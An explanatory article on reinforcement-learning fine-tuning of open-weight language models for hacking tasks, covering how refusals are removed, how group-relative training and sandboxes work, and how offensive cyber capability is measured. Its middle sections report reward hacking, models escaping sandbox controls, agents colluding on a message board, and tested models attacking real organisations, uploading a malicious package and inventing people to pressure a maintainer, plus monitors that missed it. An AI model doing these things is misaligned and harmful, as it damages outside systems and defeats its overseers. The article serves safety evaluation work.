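# Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning of Open-Weight Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks

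## What does it mean to train an open-weight model for hacking?

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning for offensive cyber tasks means further training an existing language model, by trial and error, to attack computer systems. The tasks range from finding and exploiting software flaws to writing malicious code that security products fail to catch. Many developers now publish their models for anyone to download, and whoever downloads one can train it further on rented computers without telling the developer. The method was developed in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer at almost no cost. Much of hacking can be checked the same way, because an attack on a test system either gets in or fails.

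Security firms are interested in this kind of training because they want models that help them test and defend networks. AI developers and governments want to know how dangerous other people could make a published model.

### Open weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to predict text. Training sets these numbers. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. A developer that keeps the weights private sells access over the internet, so every request passes through machines it controls, where the developer can filter, log or block requests.

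Some of these models are now very large and perform close to the best. In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that developers anywhere may download, run and adapt it, and that it ranked third in overall intelligence in Artificial Analysis's tests, behind two closed models. In November Moonshot published the weights of a newer flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Publishing weights can make commercial sense. Krywko's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) recounted that demand for K3 exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity within three days, and that published weights let other organisations host the model on their own computers.

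A developer who releases a model's weights gives up much of their control over it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a content filter outside the model works only while the user leaves it on, and that no central party can monitor what users do. Release is also irreversible, which they illustrate with two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written, because nobody can reliably withdraw the copies already downloaded.

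Open weights also have benefits to weigh against these risks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits them with more transparency, wider outside testing and a less concentrated market. Open-weight models are useful to researchers in large part because anyone can modify them, which also makes the training described here possible.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

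Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower task. It is usually called malicious fine-tuning when its purpose is to remove refusals or raise harmful capability, even if the developer's own staff do it to test risk.

Most developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff, distinguishes "anti-refusal training", which teaches a model to comply with such requests, from training that makes it better at the dangerous work itself. Anti-refusal training leaves the model's abilities roughly unchanged but makes them available to anyone who asks. A model that could not find a flaw in a program before this training will try to find it afterwards, but will still fail.

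Removing refusals is easy. Wallace and his co-authors brought gpt-oss to a refusal rate near zero on unsafe requests without lowering its scores on a general science test. Casper and his colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Training meant to suppress harmful capabilities and resist tampering has not held up much better so far. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current methods.

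Fewer refusals and greater skill are easy to confuse in test results, because a refusal and a failure both score zero. On one set of biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it declined to answer, so part of the later gain from fine-tuning came from removing refusals rather than adding knowledge. On OpenAI's hacking tests, the model had never refused, so anti-refusal training had nothing to add. A fair baseline for claims that fine-tuning made a model "better at hacking" is therefore the same model with its refusals already removed.

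Adding skill takes more: suitable tasks, a way to tell success from failure, and computing time. It can also happen without bad intent. Wallace and colleagues note that harmful capability may be a by-product of training for ordinary science or security work. The model's abilities at release are only a starting point for a developer deciding whether to publish it, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models to include malicious fine-tuning.

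### Learning by imitation and learning by trial

Supervised fine-tuning, one of the two main ways to fine-tune for skill, trains a model to imitate example answers or recorded task attempts. The training program shows the model a problem and a good solution, then adjusts the weights to make each successive word of that solution more probable. This works well where good examples are plentiful, but they tend to be scarce for hard technical work because somebody has to write down every step, including the false starts that experts usually leave out.

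Reinforcement learning doesn't need worked solutions. The model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For language models, the score used to come usually from a reward model, a second neural network trained on human judgements of which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a function that automatically checks for success and kept the rest of the method. It named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

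The handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) sets out the practical advantages of a checking program. It returns the same score for the same answer every time, it takes almost no compute to run, and flattery in an answer cannot raise the score, as it might with a learned scorer. The last advantage holds only when passing the check is the same as reaching the goal. When it isn't, training can produce reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward without doing the intended task. Many goals also have no such check, since no program can settle, for example, whether a letter of condolence is kind.

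*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known demonstration. The researchers took a base model that had learned only to continue text, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and trained it on mathematics, programming and logic problems. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the output kept to a required format, not on the quality of the reasoning. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, the share of problems the model solved at one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also wrote longer answers, checked its own steps more and changed approach more often, although no one had supplied examples of either behavior. The researchers had argued beforehand that human examples limit performance, because a model that copies human reasoning cannot find a better method than the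 people it copies. The result fits that argument, though a single training run does not prove it.

DeepSeek still used imitation for the finished version, because the model trained by trial alone mixed English and Chinese within an answer and was hard to read. Training began with thousands of readable examples and later included fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples. Roughly 600,000 of these were reasoning samples, most of them correct solutions that an earlier reinforcement-trained version had produced. Imitation can also quickly teach a model a skill that another model learned slowly by trial. DeepSeek had several smaller models imitate the same 800,000 samples, and they outperformed the ordinary versions of those models.

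### The training loop

In each round of training, the model attempts a task several times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training algorithm compares the scores and updates the model. The most common version of this loop is group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

The training program selects a problem and has the model attempt it several times. The attempts differ because the model picks each word partly at random, according to probabilities it computes. A checking program then gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure.

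Next comes the comparison. A bare reward of 1 carries little information, since it might reflect an impressive solution or a trivial problem. The program therefore measures each attempt against the others on the same problem:

score = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards spread around their mean. An attempt's score, called the advantage, is positive if its reward is above that mean and negative if it is below.

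In the last step, the program changes the weights to make attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Two restraints usually keep the change small. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain from shifting an attempt's probability, and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model helps preserve its general abilities while it learns the narrow task. The loop then repeats with another problem. DeepSeek's run on the base model took 10,400 updates, each using 32 problems with 16 attempts per problem.

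The comparison within a group also reduces the computing power needed for training. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network to estimate how well the model should be doing, and this network is typically about as large as the model itself. Group relative training uses the group's average as that estimate, so it doesn't need the second network.

### Eight attempts at one sum

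Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the model makes eight attempts. Two end in the correct answer, 408, and six end in other numbers. Each correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25.

For the standard deviation, take each reward's distance from the mean, square it, average the squares and take the root. The two right answers lie 0.75 above the mean and the six wrong ones 0.25 below it. The average square is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) ÷ 8 = 0.1875, and its root is about 0.43. Each right answer then scores 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58. (This follows the convention that *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) writes out, dividing by the size of the group. Some software divides by one less than that, which gives +1.62 and −0.54 and changes nothing of substance.)

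The scores in a group always add up to zero. Their sizes depend on how rare success was:

| Right answers out of eight | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Score of each right answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
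| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

A single success among eight attempts gets a large positive score, and a single failure gets an equally large negative one, so training makes the success more likely and the failure less likely. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every score is zero, so the comparison provides no basis for preferring one attempt over another. A tiny constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero in these cases.

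The basic version of the method scores the attempt as a whole, so every word of a right answer gets the same +1.73, even words in a clumsy detour or a mistake that happened to cancel out. Over thousands of problems, useful steps appear in successful attempts more often than useless ones, and the noise averages out. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each step separately, but this requires a judge for the steps and makes the method less simple.

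A row of zeros, where all eight attempts fail, is a serious problem on hard tasks. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in four tries will fail all eight attempts only about 10% of the time. If it succeeds once in a hundred tries, 92% of its groups will be all failures, and most of the computing time is wasted. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026), in its survey of earlier work, mentions a related dispute over whether such training gives a model new capabilities or mainly amplifies what it could already do. The arithmetic supports amplification for any single problem, but it leaves open whether, over a long run, success on easier problems brings harder ones within reach.

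Alam and his co-authors ran into the all-failure problem when training open-weight models for cyber threat intelligence, the defensive work of turning reports about attacks and software flaws into standard records. One task asks for the right label out of hundreds of official categories of software weakness, and the model often missed it in all eight attempts at a question. So they showed the model the answer during training, had it write a short justification, kept the justifications that passed a check, and trained the model by imitation to produce them from the question alone. In practice, people combine imitation with trial and error, usually where trial and error alone gives the model nothing to learn from.

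### What a small team has to pay for

Building a leading general-purpose model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The published weights of such a model already contain most of its abilities, including reading, writing code and following instructions. A team that starts from those weights pays only for the further training.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives a rare itemised account of training costs. Starting from DeepSeek's existing base model, the researchers used 147,000 hours of time on Nvidia H800 chips, which came to $294,000 at an assumed rental rate of $2 an hour. The reinforcement learning run on the raw base model accounted for $202,000 of this and took 512 chips a little over eight days. The total covers only chip time for the listed runs, and excludes salaries, earlier trials on a smaller model and the cost of the base model itself. Few small teams could match the researchers'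 experience. The result was a very large model, with 671 billion parameters, that performed about as well in mathematics as the best closed systems of its day.

Narrower projects can start from much smaller models. The model that *DeepSeekMath* trained had 7 billion parameters, about one four-hundredth of Kimi K3. Reinforcement learning on some 144,000 school and competition questions raised its score on a benchmark of competition mathematics from 46.8% to 51.7%. The model had already been fine-tuned for mathematics, and the modest gain shows that cheap training does not always improve a model much. The security firm Outflank also worked at this small scale in 2025, training a model to write malware that sometimes got past a commercial defence. In OpenAI's much larger-scale risk test, Wallace and his colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in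 the millions of dollars but could not have built a model like gpt-oss alone.

Checking an attack takes more work than checking a sum, which a program can do in a fraction of a second. Somebody has to build and maintain a system that gives the model something to attack, records what happens and restores everything for the next attempt, which adds to the expense of computing time.

### From sums to security exercises

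Security professionals had capture-the-flag challenges, which can be marked automatically, long before anyone trained language models on them. The player has to find a hidden string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable program or website. To mark the answer, a program only has to compare it with the flag. People have competed at such challenges since at least 1996, when the DEF CON hacker conference held a well-known early contest.

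A cyber range is a simulated network where a person or a model has to carry out many connected steps, from initial reconnaissance to a final objective. Ranges resemble real operations more closely than single challenges do, though Wallace and his co-authors say that theirs were still less complex than a real company's systems.

Endpoint detection software watches a computer for malicious files and behaviour. Its alerts are also automatic, so defenders can use them to measure how well the software is working, and attackers can use them to check whether a piece of malware has gone unnoticed.

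In a hacking task, unlike an arithmetic problem, the model writes some reasoning, issues a command, reads the computer's output and decides what to do next, perhaps dozens of times. It may receive a reward only at the end. The training loop is still the same. *ReSyn* (2026) describes it for reasoning puzzles as raising the likelihood of solutions that pass the check and lowering that of the rest, and this description doesn't depend on what the check is for.

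Defenders can therefore use it just as well. Across four open-weight models and 12 threat intelligence tests, the method of Alam and colleagues raised scores by an average of 15.8 percentage points over the untrained versions. It beat ordinary group relative training by 4.3 points, so the ordinary training alone raised scores by about 11.5. On average, it also beat supervised fine-tuning. The tests involve labelling and classification, with the right answers in a public database, so the gains are weak evidence of how much training would improve a model's ability to break into a system.

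Hacking skills also have lawful uses. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their networks and report what they find, and a model that can find a flaw for a criminal could find it for a tester too. Capture-the-flag contests exist largely to train such testers. This overlap makes it hard to keep dangerous skills out of a model from the start. Filtering the training data has reduced what models know about some biological dangers, but Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether it can also work for offensive hacking, which is closely tied to defence.

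## What do the reward and the sandbox do?

Reinforcement learning on hacking tasks needs a reward, which scores each attempt, and a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where the model works. The reward shapes what the model learns, including unintended habits. The sandbox gives every attempt the same starting conditions and keeps attacks away from other people's systems. In 2026 several leading laboratories had trouble with both.

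### What a program can check

A security task suits automatic checking when success leaves a definite trace that a program can find with little computation and with the same result every time. A capture-the-flag challenge is the simplest case, since the program only looks for the flag. In an exercise on a simulated network, the program can check whether the model gained access it didn't have at the start. In other tasks, the model has to reproduce a known bug in a piece of software. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi on two large models, describes a training mix with a small share of such tasks and a great deal of ordinary coding.

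For malware, the signal is a security product's verdict. This signal is harder to use because a sample must both work and go undetected, and because the vendor keeps changing the product. Unlike the answer to an arithmetic problem, the verdict on a sample can change from one month to the next.

Much of an attacker's work produces no such signal. For example, no simple program can check whether a stolen document was worth stealing or whether a real employee would have believed a phone call.

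Checks that look objective can also be wrong. In coding, a test may miss something the task required, reject a valid solution, or give different results when run twice. Xiaomi's engineers had a coding agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) try each task four times. A second agent judged the solutions independently, and a task was marked for review if that agent disagreed with the tests. If a task had a reference solution, the engineers also ran the tests eight times to see whether the result changed. These checks were for coding tasks, which are well suited to automated testing.

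### When almost every attempt fails

Rewards are sparse when most attempts earn nothing, and they quickly become sparser as tasks get longer. If a task takes ten steps in a row and a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it will finish about 11% of its attempts. If it gets each step right only half the time, it will finish about one attempt in a thousand. A group of 16 attempts will then contain no successes 98% of the time, and such a group provides no signal for group-relative training.

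Xiaomi used groups of 16 attempts and discarded those in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. This keeps useless groups out of the update, but only after they have been generated. Each attempt ran to roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and generating the attempts accounted for 43.8% of the computing cost for the larger model. The whole reinforcement learning stage for that model cost $2.6 million, about nine times the cost DeepSeek itemised for its reasoning model. Over the run, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software development tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

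The model therefore needs some skill before trial and error begins. In *MiMo-V2.6*, this skill came from extended training on a mixture that included records of agents working through realistic tasks, followed by a short round of supervised fine-tuning. A capable open-weight model already has much of this skill.

Easy tasks waste groups too, because every attempt passes and earns the same reward. For some of these tasks, Xiaomi multiplied the pass-or-fail result by two scores, one for the quality of the solution and one for how the model worked. A failed attempt still earned zero, but two passing attempts could now earn different rewards.

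Variety matters because a model trained on a narrow set of tasks can learn the peculiarities of that set. Xiaomi tested this with harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and pass its commands to a computer. Its engineers trained a model on four simple harnesses and measured its coding performance on three others. The average success rate on those three rose from about 50% to 66%, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar harnesses narrowed. This is decent evidence that the coding skill carried over to new harnesses, but a model trained on one simulated network could still do badly on another with a different layout.

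### Earning the reward without doing the work

A reward based only on passing the tests is the same however the model passes them. Some of the clearest documented cases of reward hacking come from ordinary code repair, where the model is asked to fix a bug in an old version of a public program and the maintainers' fix is already online. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a model that was asked to repair a fault in the testing tool pytest and instead installed a newer release and read the fix there. Given a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, a model went to download the corrected file, and given one in Django, a web framework, it looked up the history of the original bug report.

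Xiaomi's engineers removed leftover files and later project history that could reveal an answer, cut the environments off from the network, and added instructions against looking up existing solutions. They then used a "hack agent" to search the prepared environments for remaining shortcuts. It found many that had never turned up in training, so they cleaned up the environments and repeated the search until it found none. During training, they also audited attempts and gave confirmed cheating a reward of zero. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts throughout, not counting any cheating the audits missed.

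Some shortcuts are harder to call cheating. Models that Xiaomi trained to pass tests, with no second judge of quality, increasingly wrote code that hid errors or relaxed its own checks. This code passed the tests but was harder to maintain.

The problem also arises at the companies with the most experience of this training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were producing new ones faster than the company could vet them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of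 the environments in use for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repair. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

To find out how much harm such faults could do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it would also tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models behaved as badly. The comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to more dangerous behavior. It is also an extreme case, since all 80 environments were faulty and another language model simulated the results of every action.

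Sparse rewards and reward hacking make each other worse. If a task is impossible by the intended route, every honest attempt scores zero. If one attempt then succeeds by cheating, it is the only success in its group, and the training algorithm gives it the largest positive score available. Difficulty seems to matter even outside training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested already trained models on games with planted shortcuts. The models cheated more on harder games, and explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating but did not end it.

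### What a sandbox is for

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses. The sandboxes restrict what code the model can run and whether its actions reach the outside world.

One purpose of the sandbox is to reset the environment between attempts. An attempt may delete files, change passwords or crash a program, but every attempt has to start from the same state. Otherwise the comparison within a group would partly measure what earlier attempts left behind. For its general office tasks, Xiaomi restored each sandbox to a fixed starting point and kept all the data locally, which also avoided network delays and the limits of outside services.

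Isolation keeps each attempt separate from other attempts and from the answers. If a model can read notes from another attempt, its success is weak evidence that it could solve the task without them. With internet access, a model given a repair task can search for an existing fix instead of writing its own, as Xiaomi found.

Containment protects people and systems outside the sandbox. A model practising attacks is meant to break into whatever it can reach, so its escape could do more harm than that of an office assistant, which might send an unwanted email. Anthropic notes that hacking tests push a model to persist and work around obstacles, and that evaluators run these tests many thousands of times, so even a rare failure is likely to occur.

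### Models that reached real systems

In 2026, models being tested attacked real organisations in three separate sets of incidents. The models came from large companies and ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full ability.

The most extensive breach occurred during OpenAI's own tests in July. Its models broke through the controls meant to keep them off the internet, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this. The models were working on ExploitGym, a difficult benchmark in which a model has to exploit software to retrieve a flag, and a main reason for the intrusion was that they searched for solutions online.

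OpenAI concluded that four patterns were behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents taking on one another's goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but they kept working because the benchmark's public materials described a second check, on whether the model had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the extra work could not have raised the agents' scores.

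OpenAI also says that training may have contributed to the behaviour. One training run that contributed to the research model rewarded complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the surrounding systems, and this cheating became more frequent over the run. A correlation within one run cannot establish that the training caused the later behaviour. Some agents declined to take part after reading about the attacks on the message board.

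OpenAI also blamed its own precautions. Its monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, weren't running on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all tool-using training and testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

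The second set of incidents involved Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several laboratories. Irregular told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a fault in the set-up had left the connection open. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google then broke into real systems. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular denied this was a "sandbox escape". The first three laboratories to disclose incidents also blamed a misconfiguration. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May. The models retrieved no information, according to Kerns (2026) in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

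Sources disagree about how much the models are to blame. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that the disclosures described one supplier's mistake, and that a model behaving aggressively in what it takes for an exercise is doing what the exercise requires. Anthropic had leaned the same way in July, calling its incidents closer to operational failures. It withdrew that judgement in September after a longer investigation, which also brought its count of incidents to four. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to the models' recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet.

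The evidence for the revised view is fairly strong. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic's researchers reran it from points in the record with clearer signs that the systems were real, it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. The open connection made the harm possible, but it doesn't explain why the models continued after seeing evidence that their targets were real.

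It is less clear whether training taught them to do so. In August, Anthropic suspected that leftover faults in its training environments were partly responsible. In September, its investigation found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, which had not become more common over the training runs examined. Adding training environments aimed at good conduct did reduce the biased reasoning. In a simulated replica, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

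Anthropic's tests of its own monitors on the incidents bear on OpenAI's confidence in monitoring. Its reasoning monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's separate real-time monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, caught these behaviours reliably. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, and state in the prompt what the model may and may not touch.

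In the third case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left the internet connection on, with the developers' misuse filters off, to measure what the models could do under realistic conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious one, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

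No model tried to break out of AISI's sandbox. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence on a hard task. A mistake in some prompts also made the task look impossible to solve within bounds, but agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task's scope.

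## How is offensive cyber capability measured?

Testers measure a model's hacking ability mainly with capture-the-flag challenges, benchmarks built from flaws in real software, and cyber ranges. Challenges mostly test one skill at a time, while ranges test whether a model can carry an attack through many connected steps. The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets, how long it may work, and what counts as success. The developer of a fine-tuned model often chooses these conditions, so they need checking before anyone accepts a claim that the model beats a general-purpose one.

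### Seventy short tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 "narrow" tasks, which are self-contained exercises in skills such as attacking websites, cryptography and reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code). AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would typically need to complete them.

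| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

AISI uses only 70 tasks from a suite of 96 so that it can compare new models with old ones. A model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI reports the average success rate. Only eight of the 70 are expert tasks, so a model that solves one more of them on every attempt raises its expert score by 12.5 percentage points but its overall score by only 1.4.

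The low token limit also helps AISI compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures each task by the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without the limit, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate this figure. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI cannot use the suite to determine how much longer a task the model could solve.

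A low token limit can also make a capable model look weak. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) analysed runs of ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still solving more tasks as they neared the limit. Agents use tokens quickly because they reread much of their earlier work at every step, and everything they read counts towards the limit. But a low limit doesn't always change how models compare. When AISI repeated its comparison of open and closed models with 50 million tokens and all 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

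### Flaws in real software

Benchmarks of real vulnerabilities use flaws that programmers accidentally left in widely used software, rather than planted ones. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 recent flaws from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It gives the model each flaw and tests how far the model can get toward a working attack, so it doesn't measure the ability to find flaws.

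ExploitBench scores progress in stages, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used it to test an open-weight model in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% but did not reach the final stage on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. Both results are needed to show that K3 made partial progress but never completed an attack.

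The two institutes also place models on a single scale that combines several benchmarks and accounts for task difficulty. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves a given task half the time would solve it about 91% of the time with 400 more points. The scale helps compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, but K3's score comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the others.

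### A network with 32 steps

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers divided into four subnets. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the standard test, the model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, 40 times the allowance for a short task. In the runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the model received feedback on whether it had finished the whole attack but not on partial progress.

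AISI reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of complete attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model averaged 22 steps and completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. Kimi K3 later averaged 17 steps and completed one attack. Ten runs that all stopped at step 17 would also average 17, so the average alone may not show whether any run completed the attack.

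Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, at the 95% confidence level. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 runs, but even the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be due to chance.

Because the steps depend on one another, a range provides little evidence about skills needed after the point where a model gets stuck. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it by getting stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure says little about its ability to attack industrial systems. AISI also notes that a stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacked a particular skill or could not sustain a long plan.

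Testing the same model on short tasks can help distinguish these explanations. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had technical depth comparable to leading closed models on bounded tasks but completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces those scenarios, says models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own errors. A specialist model trained on short challenges could have the same weakness.

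### One attempt or several

Success per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. Success within k attempts is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k tries. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of solving it within k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose two models face the same ten tasks. Model A always solves four of them and never the other six. Model B solves each task one time in five.

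| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 40% | 20% |
| Success within 2 attempts | 40% | 36% |
| Success within 3 attempts | 40% | 49% |
| Success within 5 attempts | 40% | 67% |
| Success within 10 attempts | 40% | 89% |
| At least 2 successes in 5 attempts | 40% | 26% |

Model A is ahead with one or two attempts, and Model B is ahead with three or more. McFadyen and colleagues use the standard in the last row to judge whether a task is within a model's reach, since a single success might be luck. Model A is ahead again by that standard, although the models and tasks have not changed.

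The right measure depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An attacker who can retry unnoticed mainly needs to succeed at least once in many attempts, while one whose first mistake alerts the defenders needs a high success rate per attempt. The two measures are also relevant to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or amplifies old ones. Training that only made a model more reliable at tasks it could already solve would raise its success rate per attempt but barely change its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Studies of specialist models should therefore report both measures.

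Published figures mix averages with counts of what a model achieved at least once. Z.ai's own test notes for its newer model, *GLM-5.3*, report an average for one 41-task benchmark and a "coverage" result that counts anything the model achieved in any of three rounds. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in October 2026, its headline result was 3 of 13 scenarios completed at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) compared this with GPT-6 Astra's 9 of 10, but noted that the tests were not identical. The gap is large enough to suggest a real difference in ability, but we can't tell how large that difference is from the two fractions.

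### What a fair comparison needs

Specialist and generalist models should get the same number of attempts and the same budget. Testers also have to decide whether to use that budget for one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting it helped least on tasks where the environment keeps its state between actions. Hacking tasks work this way, although the finding came from coding and mathematics. The researchers recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing models at equal budgets.

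Feedback can also raise scores, so a specialist model tested with a live checker should not be compared with a generalist tested without one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. On some other benchmarks the feedback made no significant difference, but evaluators should not assume the same of hacking tests.

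Tools are harder to equalise because the same commands and software may suit one model better than another, and a developer has more reason to adjust them for its own model than for a rival's. Adjusting tools for a model is part of elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do. AISI says its tests probably understate the capability of open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to optimise for them.

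Evaluations should report refusals separately from failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's narrow tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, and UK AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times. UK AISI and CAISI tested closed American models with their outer safeguards disabled. Disabling them is right for comparing ability, but the results overstate what an ordinary customer could get those models to do.

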